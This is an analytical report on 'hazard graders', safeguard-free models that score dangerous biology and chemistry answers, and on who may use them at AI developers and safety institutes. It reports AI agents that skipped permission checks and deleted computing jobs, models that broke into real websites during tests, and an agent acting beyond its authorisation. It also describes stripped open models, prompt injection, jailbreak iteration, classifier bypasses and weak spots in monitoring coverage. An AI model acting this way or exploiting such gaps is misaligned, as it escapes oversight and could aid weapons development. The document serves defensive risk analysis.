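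Most people wouldn't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in late September 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, counted more than 29,000 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. In May, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gave a narrower count of over 6,000 models whose refusals someone had edited out by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

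Tech Against Terrorism also tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Eighty-one models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. All 13 stripped models failed. The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 for safety, while a stripped version scored about 3.

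These scores measure willingness to answer. CBS News notes that the test doesn't show whether a person could act on the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists using the models. An 8-billion-parameter model may answer every question about a weapon and get much of the chemistry wrong, so the figure of 29,000 repositories doesn't show how many models could give competent help.

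FAR.AI had tried to measure willingness and knowledge together in 2025. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* defines a model's effective dangerous capability as:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model that can answer 60% of questions correctly but complies with only 10% of dangerous requests would have an effective capability of 0.06, the product of the two rates. If removing its safeguards raised its compliance to 95%, it would score 0.57. FAR.AI tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry to measure accuracy. The larger models were more accurate and stayed so without their safeguards, so the effective capability of the models without safeguards rose with size. The scale exaggerates what weak models can do, because a model that guessed among four options and complied with everything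 would score about 0.25.

Some open models hardly need their safeguards removed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models, and even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous biological topics.

The largest open models are harder to use. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals from models of that size may not work and can make them less capable. They also need a lot of memory. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam has 501 billion parameters, which would fill about 250 gigabytes even at four bits each. That is too much for a laptop, though a person could rent machines that large. These obstacles would stop some novices but would be much less of a problem for a funded team.

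### What happened in a laboratory

Written advice may also help a weapon-maker less than test scores suggest. Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path, because an attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help with the practical part. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

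The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

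Nine successes are too few to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results for partial progress favour the models. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, participants with models were more likely to complete the step. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the whole core sequence, the top of the range was 2.35, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 16%, so most novices would still fail.

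The trial also gives some clues about what a grader could add, although it didn't include one. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used models requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the correct ones. A reliable grader might have rejected the incorrect requests before anyone wasted time on them. But participants could send assembled DNA for sequencing every day and learn within 24 hours whether it was right, and they still found that task much harder than the researchers had expected. A novice may know that an attempt has failed without knowing how to make a better one.

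How reassuring the trial is depends partly on how closely it resembles a real attempt. The researchers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not requiring participants to combine the tasks into one project. But participants couldn't study outside their sessions, and a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks. Epoch AI had warned in 2025 that trials like this might understate the danger because real attackers would have more time and stronger motives.

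Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that people overstate how much of a barrier hands-on knowledge is. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives through complex chemical syntheses, and argue that language models can put into words what such success requires. The case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at difficult chemistry, but not how many others tried and failed. Growing a virus also takes different skills.

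The models in the trial are well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. The trial also used internet access alone as its baseline, so someone who already has a stripped open model should get less uplift from a hazard grader than the trial's comparison would suggest, unless the grader is much better than the open model.

### How far ahead the best models are

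Evaluators have good reason to choose a grader at or above expert level, because weaker graders miss the mistakes of strong models. The best closed models are ahead of the open ones, and if that lead is large enough, an open model can't replace a frontier grader.

The Virology Capabilities Test gives some idea of what expert level means. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave it and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test to a group of ten people from non-scientific backgrounds. Each person alternated between tasks with mid-2025 models to help and tasks with only the internet:

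| Who took the test | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 41.3% |

Novices with models beat experts on both tests, but there were only ten novices, and the tests were written and didn't require anyone to keep cells alive.

Models have since moved further ahead. SecureBio found in April 2026 that the pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored experts on all its written knowledge tests. That supports the view that a frontier grader would be above expert level, but open models have outscored experts too. Beam, released in November 2026, scored 61% on the pathogen test, the highest of the 13 open models compared. It was also among the highest on the virology test, where experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

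These tests resemble grading because they ask which of several statements are correct. If each question had seven statements and a test-taker judged each one independently, an expert's score of 31% would mean judging about 85% of statements correctly, and Beam's 61% would mean about 93%. By this rough calculation, Beam makes fewer than half as many errors per statement as an expert. A stripped copy that kept this ability could already judge short claims well, though a whole protocol is harder to judge.

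Estimates of closed models' remaining lead over open-weight models are mostly in months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by several months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on one biological troubleshooting test in August 2025. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese developer Moonshot has said that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, though it beats some closed models on particular tasks.

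Open and closed models can score similarly on familiar tests even when the gap between them is larger. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test items no longer help distinguish models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. If closed models lead mainly on those tasks, their advantage would be greatest where a weapon-maker most needs help. Open and closed models also differed as graders in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemical-weapons test, where the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro caught far more planted mistakes than the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Both models date from 2025, and nobody has published a similar comparison of the best open and closed models of late 2026.

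A grader's lead over publicly available models is widest before a release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to a helpful-only version of a launch candidate for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. At that stage, the public couldn't use even the ordinary version. Open models may catch up with a grader within a year, but the developer will probably have replaced it with a stronger one by then. A stolen copy would therefore give someone a temporary advantage, which they could keep if they had continuing access to the developer's newest grader. A temporary advantage may matter little to an attacker who can wait for the next open model.

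### Who gains from which access

A novice who can't produce a plausible plan gets nothing from a grader that only returns verdicts. They need open access to the model so they can ask where to start and what to do when something goes wrong. An open model stripped of its safeguards can replace this kind of help most easily. The grader then adds only as much as its answers are better than that model's, and a novice may be unable to use all of the improvement. On a test of ordinary molecular biology methods, novices in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study scored 25.3% with help from models, while the best model alone scored 49.2%.

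The spread of open models makes open access to a grader less valuable, but it could make the grader's verdicts more useful, because a novice with a stripped model can generate candidate answers to be graded. In the same study, about half of the participants with access to models expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and a reliable verdict would tell them which to trust. The share of responses in which a major error was corrected rose by an estimated 37 percentage points (95% range 6 to 67) with access to models. The researchers suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explanations do.

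Skilled teams can make better use of those verdicts because they can write good candidates, understand why one might have failed and carry out the one that passes. How much they gain depends on the checking they can already do. In the earlier example, the best grader cut the average number of attempts from 20 to just over one. If a stripped open model already gets the team down to three, the best grader saves only about two more. The team's own specialists and experiments reduce the gain in the same way.

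A grader's verdicts may therefore be most useful to small teams that have real training but few specialists and little room to experiment. RAND (2026) draws a related distinction in its August strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. It says that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but that higher costs or a greater chance of being caught are more likely to deter a well-funded group or state. A state weapons programme can employ its own experts and test its own designs, so a grader may save it time without giving it a new ability.

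The chance of discovery also affects which model an attacker would choose. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. Anthropic could see the misuse because it oversees the system Claude runs on. A careful attacker might prefer a weaker model on their own machines to a better grader whose use is logged, unless they were an insider or contractor whose queries looked like ordinary work.

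### When the marginal uplift is large, small or nil

A grader is likely to add substantial uplift when it catches important mistakes that the best open models miss and its user can produce plausible plans and carry them out. The uplift is larger if the user can submit many plans unnoticed or read detailed critiques. Open access to an unreleased helpful-only model could also give large uplift if the model can solve a step that no public model can, since the user wouldn't need to supply the answer first.

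A grader provides little marginal uplift if it is only slightly better than what the person can download. It also provides little to a novice who can get good advice but can't carry it out, or to a programme whose own specialists would have found the same mistakes. Limiting submissions reduces the uplift from verdicts, though a team with one nearly finished plan may need only a few verdicts.

A grader can add nothing to the help an attacker already has. If an evaluator uses a publicly downloadable model with its safeguards removed, an ordinary prompt and no secret grading material, an attacker can set up the same grader. Adding an expert rubric changes this, because it may make a public model a much better judge. The grader's verdicts also don't help someone who has no plans to submit, or anyone at all if it passes working and failing plans at the same rate.

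Marginal uplift can be negative. A person who trusts a poor grader over their own better judgement may abandon a sound plan or spend months on one that fails. Evaluators can't rely on a grader's errors for protection, because they have good reason to make their graders more accurate.

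## Who may use safeguard-free graders at AI developers

The better a hazard grader is, the more it matters who can use it. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a grader made from a model that strong would need close control. A developer can protect the model's weights, limit who can query the grader and what they get back, record what users do, isolate the grader from other systems, and make permissions expire.

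Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 describe many of its controls and several of their failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by August. OpenAI also makes safeguard-free variants, such as the helpful-only candidate for GPT-5.6 Sol that SecureBio tested, so it faces the same problem.

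### Protecting the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on their own machines, out of reach of the developer's other controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, lists ten measures Anthropic takes against such copying. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

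Another measure limits how fast data can leave the network. A model of Beam's size fills about 250 gigabytes, so if the limit were one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need more than ten days to copy it, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit does almost nothing to protect a rubric, because the file is tiny.

A helpful-only version needs at least as much protection as the ordinary one. Its lack of refusals adds less risk than it seems to, because someone who stole the ordinary weights could probably remove the refusals easily. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic gives every derivative of a model the same level of protection as the original. The company also believes that its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them, so it protects them less heavily. A grader made from one of those models would need much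 less protection, if it is good enough for the evaluator's work.

Anthropic says its protections should make stealing model weights difficult for most attackers, but not for sophisticated insiders or anyone with a state behind them. At first, the company excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but in May 2025 it amended its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) to exclude sophisticated insiders generally. The people who run a developer's graders are insiders, and some may be sophisticated enough to fall under this exclusion.

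According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects stealing model weights to become more tempting as it closes the easier ways of using its models without safeguards. Strict rules about who may query a grader could therefore increase the incentive to steal its weights.

### Deciding who may send queries

A person can misuse a grader without access to its weights, so the developer also needs to control who can query it. The closest public example of such control is Anthropic's system of exemptions from its blocking classifiers.

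Customers can get an exemption if their legitimate work requires one. Anthropic's staff vet these customers by hand, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that they assess whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them, not counting government users.

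Before November 2025, a large organisation could get an exemption that covered everyone in it. Anthropic now exempts individual employees who can show they need it, though it still reviews the whole organisation's security. If 200 of a company's 10,000 employees work with pathogens, a thief would have 98% fewer accounts to exploit. Anthropic also started asking whether an organisation's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

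Anthropic doesn't require blocking classifiers for Claude Gov, a version for US government work that runs on Amazon's cloud networks for Secret and Top Secret material. Users need a security clearance, access to an isolated network, and a location that meets government standards for handling highly sensitive information. Anthropic is willing to serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for, and notes that millions of people hold these clearances. A clearance shows that the government trusts someone with secrets but doesn't establish that they need detailed answers about pathogens, which is closer to what Anthropic asks about employees of large companies.

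Before giving someone access to a hazard grader, the developer would ideally ask whether they are trustworthy and whether they have a good reason to use it. Many trustworthy employees have no such reason, and a person who has one may still be untrustworthy.

Even good vetting can't stop an approved person from later deciding to misuse their access, or a thief from using that person's account. In 2025, Anthropic listed misuse of exemptions as one way an attacker might get sustained help, although it considered this unlikely. The company pays outside firms to watch for leaked API keys (codes that let software use a model), particularly on markets selling keys from exempt organisations.

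### Limiting users to verdicts

Someone who only needs to know how a model scored doesn't need to converse with the grader. The developer can put the grader behind a small program that accepts an answer, adds the prompt and rubric, and returns a score, so that users can't ask the grader how to make a weapon.

A skilled person could still search by submitting one version after another, so the program also needs a limit on submissions. A search might take dozens of them. In Anthropic's 2025 public jailbreak challenge, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from a rubric grader on the sixth of eight questions. A limit of ten submissions per question would have stopped them, but a limit of ten a day would only have delayed them until at least the fourth day.

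Verdict-only access works only if the user can't change the grading prompt. Anyone who can edit it freely can replace it with their own question, and so has open access. The engineers who write the prompt need to edit it, and the specialists who check the grader may need to read its full reasoning. Most people who run evaluations need neither. A developer could give them the scores and let them ask a specialist to look into any that seem wrong.

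### Keeping logs and reading them

Logs can help investigators trace misuse, even when someone submits a plan in pieces, but only if the developer keeps them long enough to connect the requests. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has caught some attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take weeks or months of queries, so 30 days might be too short.

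Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic uses AI monitors to check samples of its own staff's traffic, and how much they read depends on the type of traffic. These are the rates for the monitor that reads both prompts and replies, with the chance that it would read at least one of 50 queries if it sampled each independently:

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Chance of reading at least one of 50 queries |
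|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with a possible real-world effect, from common coding software | 25% | almost 100% |
| Other API traffic that shows signs of tool use | 0.2% | 10% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 1% |

An employee who simply asked a model about pathogens would probably fall into the last row, unless another monitor had flagged the conversation. Even if the monitor read the conversation, it might not flag it, because it is designed to catch misbehaviour by the model, such as sabotage or deceiving the user. A model that honestly answers an employee's dangerous question is doing neither. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, though it logs most of that traffic.

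Anthropic built these monitors for a different purpose, so their low coverage of ordinary conversation isn't necessarily a mistake. But it means a developer can't assume its general monitoring will protect a hazard grader. Few people should need to converse with the grader, so a reviewer could read every one of those conversations. Routine grading produces far too much text for a reviewer to read, but software could search it for unusual patterns, such as one person submitting many slightly different versions of the same plan.

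Anthropic also used to put more effort into searching past customer traffic for jailbreaks, but by February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. A record of refusals and blocked queries is of little use if the people who receive it don't know what to do next, so a developer should decide in advance who can suspend an account and on what evidence.

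### Keeping the grader separate

A malicious answer can contain hidden instructions to the grader, an attack known as prompt injection. If the grader can use the internet or other tools, it might send its rubric or reasoning to an outsider, even if its software returns only a score. Removing that access prevents this kind of leak.

Anthropic considered a related threat, in which an attacker hijacks an AI agent that has internet access and is exempt from the classifiers, then uses it to work on a biological weapon. The company thinks this is extremely unlikely to give meaningful uplift. One of its arguments, highlighted on ai.rud.is, is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already make money by using them for ordinary work without paying, yet no large operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence that attacks are hard to sustain at scale, but weaker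 evidence about a single attack on a valuable grader, since the attacker might need to succeed only once.

Separation can also fail by accident. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests and broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its tests after similar events at OpenAI.

In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't be sure because it wasn't monitoring the agents. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. A grader running on those computers would have been exposed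 to the agents, no matter how carefully the company had chosen the grader's human users.

Separation doesn't protect against the people who have access. It also slows their work, because they can't easily move answers in or results out, and this may tempt them to create a workaround.

### Letting permission expire

The agents in that case were following instructions that nobody had revisited. Permissions can also go unreviewed, so someone who needed open access to a grader for a two-week project might still have it a year later.

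In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to make access to model weights temporary. An employee would have to give a reason, get approval and receive only the permissions needed for the task. The same rules could apply to graders, with access ending when the evaluation does. Expiry limits how long a forgotten account or stolen key remains useful, but it doesn't prevent misuse while access lasts, and it achieves little if managers renew every permission without checking whether the person still needs it.

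### Eleven months without classifiers

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a failure involving several of these controls. AI developers pay people to chat with models and rate their answers, then use the feedback in training. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block biological weapons content in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

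That was about five times the number of people who could have had approved exemptions in February, excluding government users. Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open, and later wrote that the report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Traffic with this flag could pass without the classifiers blocking it. The flag also turned off logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers received no warnings.

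A safer flag would have turned off the blocking and left the logging on. The classifiers would then have recorded what they would otherwise have stopped, and a stream of such records from contractors' accounts would probably have exposed the mistake much sooner. Anthropic could also have regularly tested every route to its models with a harmless phrase that the classifiers were set to block. If a reply came back, staff would have known that the classifiers weren't running on that route.

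Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the people involved. Anthropic says many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, who would try to make known weapons. Before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

These models lacked blocking classifiers but were not helpful-only, and nobody had set them up as hazard graders. The case is still relevant because the raters were doing by hand what a grader does automatically. People can rate answers without talking to the model, yet the vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Red-teamers need to do so because their job is to find questions that draw out bad answers. If Anthropic had allowed conversations only for people whose tasks required them, the same flag would have exposed the models to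 far fewer workers.

Anthropic then tried to find out whether anyone had taken advantage. Because the warnings were missing, it had to go back to the conversations themselves. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff in the review |
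|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | none reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts in the last row, but weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read a random sample of 30. Even with no clear misuse in that sample, as many as 34 of the 378 could plausibly involve misuse. Red-teaming also would have given an attacker the best excuse for asking dangerous questions, so those transcripts deserved the closest reading.

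The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. If it read only what people had typed, it could have overlooked an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous reply. Anthropic presumably knows which of its red-teaming exercises dealt with biological weapons, so it could estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed by checking what share of those transcripts it had flagged.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations are reassuring if an attacker needs months of guidance, but in 2025 Anthropic had acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out later without the model. Mowshowitz similarly argues that one conversation could help a lot if the attacker is stuck on only one or two problems. A trained team that wanted a verdict on a nearly finished plan would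 be in that position.

Anthropic also concluded that other gaps like this one are now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to what Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) describes as low but not negligible. Mowshowitz agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main worry. He writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without any, rather than a jailbreak. A developer with a helpful-only grader should take the same possibility seriously, because an outsider who found a route around the grader's access checks would face neither filters nor trained refusals.

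### Contractors with an API key

A second incident also involved people at data-labelling vendors. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biology content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day.

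The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone used the access for biological weapons. He would worry more about distillation, which means training another model on the outputs.

The contractors didn't need to defeat the protections on the weights, because the key let them use the model without taking the weights. A key normally works for anyone who holds it, so a system that checks only the key can't distinguish an approved employee from a contractor who has taken that employee's key. For a hazard grader, the developer could issue keys that work only on approved machines and only for submitting answers to be graded. Someone who stole one could at worst get verdicts, and only from inside the developer's network.

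Making keys expire after a day might have helped less than it seems, because the contractors could perhaps have used the same flaw to get a new one each morning. Anthropic responded quickly only after an outside tip alerted it to the problem.

### Tying answers to credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a more systematic way to decide who gets which answers. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and the wording often doesn't reveal which. An attacker can also split a harmful question into several that look routine. Wybitul would therefore base these decisions on evidence that is harder to fake than a user's own explanation.

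In this scheme, a classifier sorts each answer into a risk category, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials required for that category. Everyday answers require none. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or cybersecurity, the user needs a verified email address from an institution, and an authorised person there must confirm the affiliation. The system logs these users' activity for audits. It still refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

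Wybitul doesn't discuss hazard graders, and the scheme would need several changes before it could control access to them. Much of what a hazard grader reads is clearly harmful, so the system would block it even for a legitimate evaluator. The developer would have to add a category for evaluators, preferably with permission that covers one named evaluation and expires when that evaluation ends.

A verdict also doesn't look dangerous. A classifier that examines only the grader's reply will find nothing to restrict in "7 out of 10", even though the user may learn from the score that a weapons plan is nearly right. The simplest solution is to require the credential before anyone can submit an answer.

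Wybitul's more speculative design would address this problem by training the model to keep its knowledge of a risky subject in a small separate module. Whenever the model needed that module, a gate would open and the system would check the user's credentials. A grader that used its virology module to mark an answer would trigger the check even if it returned only a number, but a grader with a detailed rubric might not need the module. The underlying training method has had promising results in smaller models, but Wybitul says it still needs testing in large ones.

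In a large evaluation, software sends the grader the answers, often thousands of them. If the software has its own credential, everyone who can start an evaluation gets its access to the grader. The system should check that the person who started the run is allowed to use the grader, and record their name with the results.

Credentials also confirm where someone works, but not what they intend. Many of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms could probably have passed Wybitul's check, since they had real employers who could vouch for them. A credential that also specified the task might have made a difference. Raters could then have seen only the answers they were rating, and red-teamers could have held conversations that someone reviewed. Specifying the task would likewise let most evaluators receive scores from a hazard grader while a few specialists queried it directly.

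Wybitul acknowledges that verification can reduce privacy, give some people less access than others and block legitimate users by mistake. These problems should be smaller inside a company, which already knows who its employees are and can quickly correct a wrong refusal. Contractors are harder to verify, because the company may know them only through a vendor that has an interest in filling the job.

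## How safety institutes, outside evaluators and laws treat them

Developers also share safeguard-free models with government institutes and independent evaluators, which use them to find out what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. These organisations often also need to grade free-text answers, and a developer has little control over a grader, its rubrics or its verdicts once they are on someone else's computers.

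### What the government institutes receive

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, which is part of NIST, reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from across government may take part in the tests, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. The announcement doesn't mention which models grade the answers.

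A model with reduced safeguards may be far from helpful-only, because disabling system-level safeguards can leave its trained refusals in place. GPT-5.5 kept its trained refusals when SecureBio tested it without its biological filter. TechInformed reports that government agencies disabled system-level safeguards on closed American models when comparing them with the open-weight Kimi K3 on hacking tasks.

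OpenAI has given AISI helpful-only models. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI let the testers read its safety monitors' reasoning, which works much like a grader's written critique, and switched off the system that bans accounts for misuse. By the end of the main testing period, AISI thought that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would eventually ban them. AISI's testers did not face a ban, so preventing misuse by a tester depended more on AISI's supervision.

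Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, along with its evaluation criteria and direct access to its classifiers' scores. The scores helped testers refine their attacks, and a grader's verdicts could similarly help someone refine a weapons plan. The testers also built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

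Anthropic also comes close to saying that the institutes used helpful-only models as graders when it writes that these models "enabled precise harmful output scoring". The institutes may have had a helpful-only model mark the answers, perhaps because an ordinary one would refuse. Or the helpful-only model may have written reference answers, as in Anthropic's own classifier tests, while another model did the marking. In that case, the institutes would also have had reference answers or rubrics to protect. Either way, they had the helpful-only model itself, and Anthropic doesn't explain how they secured it.

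### How AISI grades answers

AISI has described its grading methods in some detail. AISI (2024) said in a May update that a language model graded some of the answers in its tests, and that staff compared the model's marks with human ones on a subset where necessary. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) sets out a fuller method for judging whether a model can guide someone through a scientific procedure.

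The model under test writes a step-by-step plan, and a grader scores it from 0 to 10 using a rubric that experts wrote. Each score requires everything the lower scores require, and the grader works upwards until it reaches a requirement the plan doesn't meet. A plan counts as feasible if it scores 5 or more, since a lower score means it lacks something essential. The researchers run the grader ten times on each plan and take the median. For each task, two experts then check five of the plans the grader scored as feasible.

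The published example task is to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without spreading the change through pollen. The grader rated 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, but when experts checked a small sample of plans it had rated feasible from the tested models, they downgraded more than 70%. If every downgrade made a plan infeasible (a score below 5), and the sample was typical of o1-preview's plans, at most about 26% of o1-preview's plans would be feasible.

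This doesn't mean that 70% of the plans would have failed. A common problem was a generic DNA vector (the molecule that carries a new gene into a cell) where the rubric required a named one. The experts applied the rubric strictly, and Pencharz and colleagues weren't sure that the requirement mattered. Still, the grader was far more lenient than the experts, even with ten runs.

Pencharz and colleagues say the graders can come from different model families to avoid bias, but they don't name the models. An ordinary commercial model could probably grade plans for petunias without refusing, so the example shows little about how AISI grades more dangerous answers.

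Some runs also include a critic, which looks for errors in the first draft so that the tested model can improve it before grading. The critic is always the same model as the one being tested. If AISI used this method on a helpful-only model, the critic would be helpful-only too, and its advice would be as sensitive as any grader's written critique.

In July 2025, AISI published a statistical framework for assessing whether graders are reliable. AISI says its security work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods. NIST notes that when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1, the published biology results came only from the American side.

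Evaluators have good reasons to keep rubrics and dangerous answers secret. Those reasons apply much less to the name of the grading model, whether it had safeguards, and how often it agreed with experts. An attacker would learn little about weapons from those facts, but other evaluators could use them to judge how far to trust the scores.

AISI has also had trouble containing a model during a test. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that on 28 July 2026 an agent behaved in ways its testers hadn't authorised. In some runs it did so even when it had the instructions to solve the task properly. AISI plans to look at actively monitoring future tests, which it said would have revealed the behaviour. A hazard grader would need the same kind of monitoring for the people who query it.

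### Outside evaluators

Private evaluators sometimes get similar models, as SecureBio did before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Separately, OpenAI invited a panel of outside specialists to question a helpful-only model and report their judgements in surveys. The specialists did the grading themselves, but they needed open access to the model to do it.

An evaluator with access to a model for testing still needs a suitable grader, and that access can be brief. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for only a week. An evaluator who wants to compare this year's models with next year's needs to use the same grader for both, since a change of grader could look like a change in the models. A borrowed helpful-only model is therefore a poor choice if the developer will soon take it back. At RAND, Persaud and colleagues had less need for an unrestricted grader because they tested stand-in techniques.

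*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examined the security of outside testing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The study drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all, and was supported by Google. It found that developers restrict access because they fear leaks, while evaluators lack the information they need for good tests.

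The framework matches six kinds of access, including access to evaluation data, with seven kinds of security risk. Several of these risks apply directly to graders, such as the theft of an evaluator's credentials or a former contractor keeping access after a project ends. The framework also assigns each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both, which is useful for a shared grader because the developer may control the model while the evaluator controls the rubric.

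Hurel and colleagues leave out government testers and open models, so their framework doesn't cover a grader at AISI or CAISI, or one that a private evaluator makes from a downloaded model.

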